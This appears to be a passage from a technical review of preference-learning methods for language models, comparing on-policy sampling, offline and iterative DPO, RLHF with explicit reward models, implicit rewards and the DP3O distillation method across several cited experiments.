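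One proposed explanation is that training on the model's own samples changes its distribution less. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives the closest distribution that is always correct. Its KL divergence from the model is $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.9. If a teacher instead supplies one particular correct answer that the model would give one time in a million, imitating it perfectly also makes the model always correct on this question, but requires a KL divergence of about 13.8.

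In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, compared with 71% for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed labels for the image task that achieved perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on responses from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Sampling from the current policy therefore seems to be a convenient way to stay close to the original model, but not the only one.

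The two groups disagree about how general this explanation is. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the relation between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. They suggest instead that a model's skills form several distinct peaks in its distribution, and that RL can move one peak without moving the others. In their simulation with two peaks, SFT lost 12% of its overlap with the old skill, while RL kept nearly all of it. With only one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT (70% against 64%), so their explanation depends on the model already having something close to the new skill.

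Training on fresh samples doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. For example, online DPO on chat prompts made Lanchantin and colleagues' model much worse at mathematics. The forgetting studies mostly used rewards that a program could check, but a reward model that favours a certain style of answer might push a policy further from where it began.

### When other data work as well or better

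Xu, Fu and colleagues compared safety training on a model's own preference pairs with safety training on an existing dataset. They started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on general instructions and took the existing pairs from SafeRLHF, whose responses the model had not generated. Each indented row adds a change to the one above it, and a separate evaluation model scored helpfulness.

| Training | Safe responses (%) | Helpfulness |
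|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| – after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| – without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| – without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own responses, round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |

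Using SFT to bring the model closer to the data raised the safety rate by 16 points, which supports the argument about distance. One round of training on the model's own responses did better, and filtering the existing pairs, without generating new responses, did better still. One of the filtered datasets also produced by far the most helpful model in the table. A reward model ranked the new responses, so the labels changed too, and the whole improvement can't be attributed to the source of the responses. Two rounds of fresh data gave the best safety result, but carefully selecting from the old pairs gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness.

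Pairing responses from different models can also provide a clear contrast that self-generated pairs usually lack. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses in a pair when they trained small models on AlpacaFarm. When they trained Mistral on UltraFeedback, which contains responses from models of very different ability, DPO raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. They think the greater contrast and the larger model both helped.

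Outside data, such as a stronger model's responses, can also supply answers the policy is unlikely to find. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples have a 0.16% chance of including a solution, so a round of iterative DPO will almost always have no correct answer to reward. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the 70B model's responses improved instruction following by about seven points more than GRPO did for both models in the table. For Llama, SFT also lowered scores on other tasks by 27.8 points, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. For Qwen the loss was only 5.6 points, which a developer who cared mainly about instruction following might reasonably accept.

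## Whether the gain comes from the samples or from the reward model

Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO and online RLHF sample fresh responses from the policy and usually score them with a separate reward model. The evidence so far has mostly concerned the samples. According to a rival account, much of the gain comes from training the reward model first, because learning to score responses takes less data than learning to write them. This could hold even if the reward model and the policy start as copies of the same network and train on the same preference pairs.

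### When RLHF and DPO give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues begin with a case in which the reward model gains nothing. Suppose it can express exactly the functions that the policy can express as implicit rewards, $h_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same loss on the same pairs, so both arrive at the same function, $h_{\hat\theta}$. Reinforcement learning then looks for the optimal policy under that reward, which is

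$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{h_{\hat\theta}(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\hat\theta}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;=\; \pi_{\hat\theta}(y|x)$$

This is the policy DPO had already found. The result holds for any dataset, so neither a shortage of data nor poor coverage alone would make the two methods find different policies.

The theorem assumes that every stage of training reaches its optimum. Real training stops early, so the source and order of the samples can still affect the result. The proof also assumes that each optimum is unique. If the data leaves gaps, many functions fit equally well, and the theorem then shows that the two sets of optima are the same but not which optimum a training run will find.

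The most important assumption is that the reward model and the policy can express the same functions. This is roughly plausible, since a reward model is usually a copy of the policy with a new output layer. Swamy and colleagues match the reward model to the policy's plain log-probabilities, so their version with a reference model also requires that the network can express the best of all possible policies. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, match it to the log-ratios, as above, and don't need this condition.

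The methods give different results when the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example. A policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first more likely makes the second less likely. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses, whose rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, DPO fits that gap by setting $\theta$ close to 1. The probabilities go from a third each to 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. The best response becomes the least likely, even though the preference labels follow the true rewards and the starting policy gives every response the same probability.

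A reward model with a separate score for each response would learn all three rewards, given enough comparisons of each kind. Reinforcement learning would then set $\theta$ close to −1, which gives the best response a probability of 67% and raises the average reward to 2.42. DPO would also have moved $\theta$ in the right direction if the dataset had compared every pair equally often.

Shi and colleagues work out which method wins in each case, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

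| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimal policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

In experiments on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, RLHF beat online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect. Online DPO won when the policy was unrestricted and only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained.

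They also prove that if the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express the same functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both because its samples show where the current policy puts its probability. So fresh samples can help even when a separate reward model has no advantage. But they prove that if only the policy is too limited, on some problems online DPO does no better than offline DPO, and RLHF beats both.

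### An experiment with matched models

Swamy and colleagues then designed an experiment to match their theorem as closely as they could. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons, though the reward model had one extra linear layer. They used DPO for every policy update, so a difference between DPO and PPO couldn't explain the results.

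The online runs sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The paper calls this "online", but sampling happened only once, before training, so it amounts to a single round of iterative DPO. One version started from the SFT model and took as many updates as one pass of offline DPO. Another started from the finished offline DPO policy and was compared with offline DPO given a second pass through the human pairs.

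Online DPO won both comparisons across three seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a further test with progressively smaller fractions of the human data, online DPO's win rate stayed roughly 10 to 12 points higher. The theorem predicts no gap, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in practice. The second comparison is more surprising because a reward model trained on pairs that the DPO policy had already learned from could still improve that policy, so the policy evidently hadn't learned everything useful from those pairs.

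### Explanations they tested

One possible explanation is that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that sampling adds no new human judgements and that one could in principle compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling. But that computation is infeasible for real text, and samples might still make a good policy easier to find.

They tested one version of that idea, that redundant data can make a search easier, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has a unique solution. If this explained the gap, more samples should help. They added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data, but the win rate barely improved. This is evidence against quantity alone explaining the gap. It is little evidence about whether fresher samples help, because the extra responses came from the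 same frozen policy.

Another explanation for the gap between online and offline methods is that offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they used the same form of regularisation in their online and offline runs, and HyPO's extra KL penalty doesn't fully close the gap.

A third hypothesis is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many systems. To test this, they built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. A round of online DPO on top of the offline policy still helped, but online DPO starting from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO.

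That last result deserves more discussion than it gets in the paper. Both runs trained on the SFT model's own summaries, but only one used a separate reward model to pick the pairs. The reward model brought no clear benefit until it scored samples from a newer policy. If training a reward model first were enough, it should have helped with both sets of samples.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They compared an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a policy's log-probability, used without a reference model. On held-out human comparisons, the ordinary reward model was best and DPO's implicit reward was worst. The ranking was the same when each was used to pick the best of many samples from the SFT or DPO policy. The separate reward model is therefore the better scorer, but these results don't explain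 why, given the same starting weights and data.

### A simple scorer narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation relies on the generation-verification gap. They suppose that the rule behind people's preferences is fairly simple and that neural networks need less data to learn simple rules. Training the reward model finds a simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. Two-stage training therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. In the version of the paper published in 2026, they conclude that two-stage training needs less data than offline training.

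A two-token response shows how a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose the reward is 1 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. After first token A, the reference model gets the second token right 90% of the time, and after B only 10%. The reward model can ignore the first token, but the policy can't. Its optimal preference for a first token $a$ depends on everything that might follow:

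$$q(a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|a)}\big[e^{r(a,b)/\beta}\big]$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A against B are about nine times as high under the optimal policy as under the reference model. Every token in a long response involves a calculation like this. DPO has to learn the results of these calculations from preference pairs, whereas RLHF learns the reward and then uses reinforcement learning to find the policy.

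Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need much more data. In their two-token task, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model can reduce its squared error to order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's bound is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. This advantage requires an estimator designed to find a few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use. Their GPT-2 experiments give some support outside the theory. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, ordinary reward learning beat DPO's implicit reward as the data got scarcer.

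Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that scoring summaries is easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. They also built two tasks in which writing should be no harder than scoring, and expected online DPO to lose its advantage on them.

The first task was to write two-word summaries, which are so short that choosing the best one involves almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, and a round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. A perfect scorer would need the reference summary for every post, and a model that had those summaries could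 copy them. Online DPO brought no improvement on this task, but another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations would fit them too. Two-word summaries have far fewer possible responses than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and fresh samples have less to add. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so its rankings may be poor, and training on poor rankings shouldn't help whichever explanation is right. If theirs is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited human data. They saw no sign of it narrowing, though the full dataset of about 93,000 comparisons may be far too small for that.

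### Why implicit rewards are less accurate

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate but dispute the reason. If they were less accurate because the policy has to learn to write good responses, a policy that can't write them should also be bad at recognising them.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one is believed to be very hard in general, although checking a proposed route is easy. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the DPO loss ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, slightly better than an explicit reward model at 98.0%, but it didn't generate any valid routes.

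This is possible because the implicit reward depends only on probability ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 1 means that the odds of a correct response against an incorrect one have grown by a factor of about 22,000. After that increase, a model that first gave the correct response one time in a billion would still give it only about one time in 45,000.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the problem to token-level cues. An explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward sums the log-ratios of individual tokens, and raising the probability of one possible next token leaves less for the others. Training a model to begin with "Yes" can therefore make "Certainly" less likely, even though they mean much the same.

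In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer a few phrases expressing agreement with a statement over others expressing disagreement. Both kinds ranked those phrases perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models were right only 2% of the time. Training had led them to score new wordings of agreement below new wordings of disagreement.

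With real preference data the differences are smaller. This table shows average accuracy for six models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback:

| Test | Explicit reward (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The last row shows that a separate reward model doesn't generalise better in every setting. But in iterative DPO, the scorer mostly judges new responses to familiar kinds of prompt, which is closer to the first two rows. Razin and colleagues also limit their claim to the accuracy of scorers, and accept that the generation-verification gap may still explain why policies trained with RLHF write better responses than those trained with DPO.

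### Changing only the scorer

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the two kinds of scorer in the same iterative loop. They used single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, with about 4,700 training prompts. To replace human judges, they trained a "golden" reward model based on Mistral-7B, which relabelled the training pairs and later scored the finished policies. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the explicit reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy.

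Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. It beat offline DPO at both sizes. On held-out pairs, the explicit reward model's preference probabilities were closer than the implicit reward's to those of the golden model. It was also better at identifying the best and worst responses in sets of 2 to 16 samples.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a policy could benefit from the explicit model without generating anything. Their offline distillation method, DP3O, trains the explicit reward model on the dataset and uses it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that each recorded winner really is better. The policy then trains with the same form of loss as the debate models at New York University, but its target probability mixes this estimate with the original label:

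$$P = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the original label. If $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.85, and training stops widening the margin once the policy's own probability reaches it.

The table shows results for the 2.8B model, averaging its win rates against the SFT model's responses and the dataset's preferred responses:

| Responses | Labels | Win rate (%) |
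|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Original labels (offline DPO) | 63.3 |
| Original dataset | Explicit model's probabilities (DP3O) | 68.0 |
| Fresh in each round | Policy's implicit reward | 66.8 |
| Fresh in each round | Explicit model's choices (iterative DPO) | 72.7 |
| Fresh in each round | Explicit model's probabilities | 74.3 |

Replacing the implicit reward with the explicit model adds 5.9 points to the iterative method. Using fresh responses instead of the dataset's adds 6.3 points when the policy learns from the explicit model's probabilities in both cases. The reward model and the samples therefore matter about equally in this experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the iterative runs also choose the best and worst of eight responses, while the dataset offers only two.

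DP3O took 1.55 hours, 42% less than iterative DPO's 2.67, though offline DPO took only 0.92. On this test DP3O recovered only half of iterative DPO's gain, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. When trained with UltraFeedback, DP3O scored higher than offline DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, by 2.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.1 for Llama 3 8B, but the two methods' MT-Bench scores were the same. For Mistral, Zhang and colleagues again report results close to those of iterative DPO, in about half the time.

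Softer labels alone don't explain DP3O's gain. Two methods that apply the same amount of smoothing to every pair scored 54.7% and 58.3%, below ordinary DPO. Taking the probabilities from an implicit reward also worked worse than taking them from an explicit model.

Further tests show how much iterative DPO depends on its scorer. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, iterative DPO scored 54.4% and DP3O 59.6%. With 45% reversed, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO to 11.3%. Iterative DPO got worse in each round because it kept training on fresh samples with unreliable labels.

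Zhang and colleagues explain the explicit model's advantage differently. They argue that the implicit reward can express more functions, and therefore needs more data and memorises more easily. They tested this by training both kinds of model for three epochs on randomly assigned labels. The implicit model memorised them almost perfectly, while the explicit one stayed at chance. This shows that DPO fits noise faster under those settings, but it probably doesn't show that the explicit model can't fit noise. Both models have more than a billion weights, which ought to be enough to memorise a few thousand labels given more training or a higher learning rate.

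### Weighing the two accounts

The strongest evidence that the gain comes from the samples is from experiments in which the scorer stays the same, so a better scorer can't explain the results. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, where a program checked every answer, online DPO still outperformed offline DPO. In Tang, Guo and colleagues' experiment, shuffling the preference pairs removed most of the benefit without changing any labels.

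But fresh samples also need good labels. Google DeepMind's online DPO did worse than offline DPO when its judge was no larger than the policy, and Zhang and colleagues' loop improved the policy far less with its implicit reward than with an explicit reward model. DP3O also improved a policy without any new samples, which sampling alone doesn't explain.

The two accounts are compatible if the reward model generalises from the human comparisons to new responses, while fresh samples determine which responses it scores. This would explain why, on Swamy and colleagues' narrower dataset, the reward model helped only after the policy had changed. GPT-4o had already labelled the kind of response the policy produced at first, but the changed policy produced responses the dataset didn't contain, which the reward model could label.

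No one yet knows how much of the gain in large models comes from the samples and how much from the reward model. Neither Swamy and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this on models above 7 billion parameters, and Swamy and colleagues' summaries were at most 53 tokens long. The split may change with scale, as the effect of shuffling did in Tang, Guo and colleagues' experiments.

Simulated preferences could also favour the explicit reward model. Zhang and colleagues' golden model is itself a reward model that outputs one score per response, so the explicit model had to imitate something built the same way. They partly addressed this with a test in which a language model judge defined the true preferences. The explicit model still predicted 82.4% of them, compared with 52.2% for a smaller model prompted to judge and 68.3% for that smaller model after training as a judge. DP3O policies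 trained with these three scorers beat the reference policy 77.1%, 70.4% and 74.8% of the time, respectively. A scorer barely better than chance was almost as useful as a much more accurate one, which suggests that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well a scorer trains a policy. Real people also disagree in ways that neither kind of simulation reproduces.

### Loops without a separate scorer

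Self-rewarding training works for at least a few rounds without a separately trained reward model, so a separate reward model isn't essential. The gain doesn't come only from longer answers.

Like an explicit reward model, however, a prompted judge reads a finished response before scoring it, so its score doesn't depend directly on how likely the policy was to write those words. Razin and colleagues studied a related design, in which a language model answers whether a response is good and the probability of "Yes" becomes the reward. In their tests, it behaved much like an explicit reward model. Self-rewarding training shows that the scorer doesn't need its own network, but it may still need a way to judge responses that doesn't rely on the policy's probability of writing them.

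DICE is harder to explain under the second account, because it improved models for two rounds using labels from the implicit reward itself. Its implicit reward also agreed with GPT-4o more often than a separate reward model trained on the same dataset did, whereas Razin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found the reverse. The DICE comparison used the model's own responses, where the margins may be different, but no one has yet explained the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues' loop with an implicit scorer also beat offline DPO by 3.5 points. A separate scorer therefore helps, but some improvement is possible without one.

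These loops did tend to fail sooner, as happened in DICE's third round. In *CREAM*, an outside scorer prevented Llama 2's collapse, but that scorer had also been trained on the benchmarks' correct answers.
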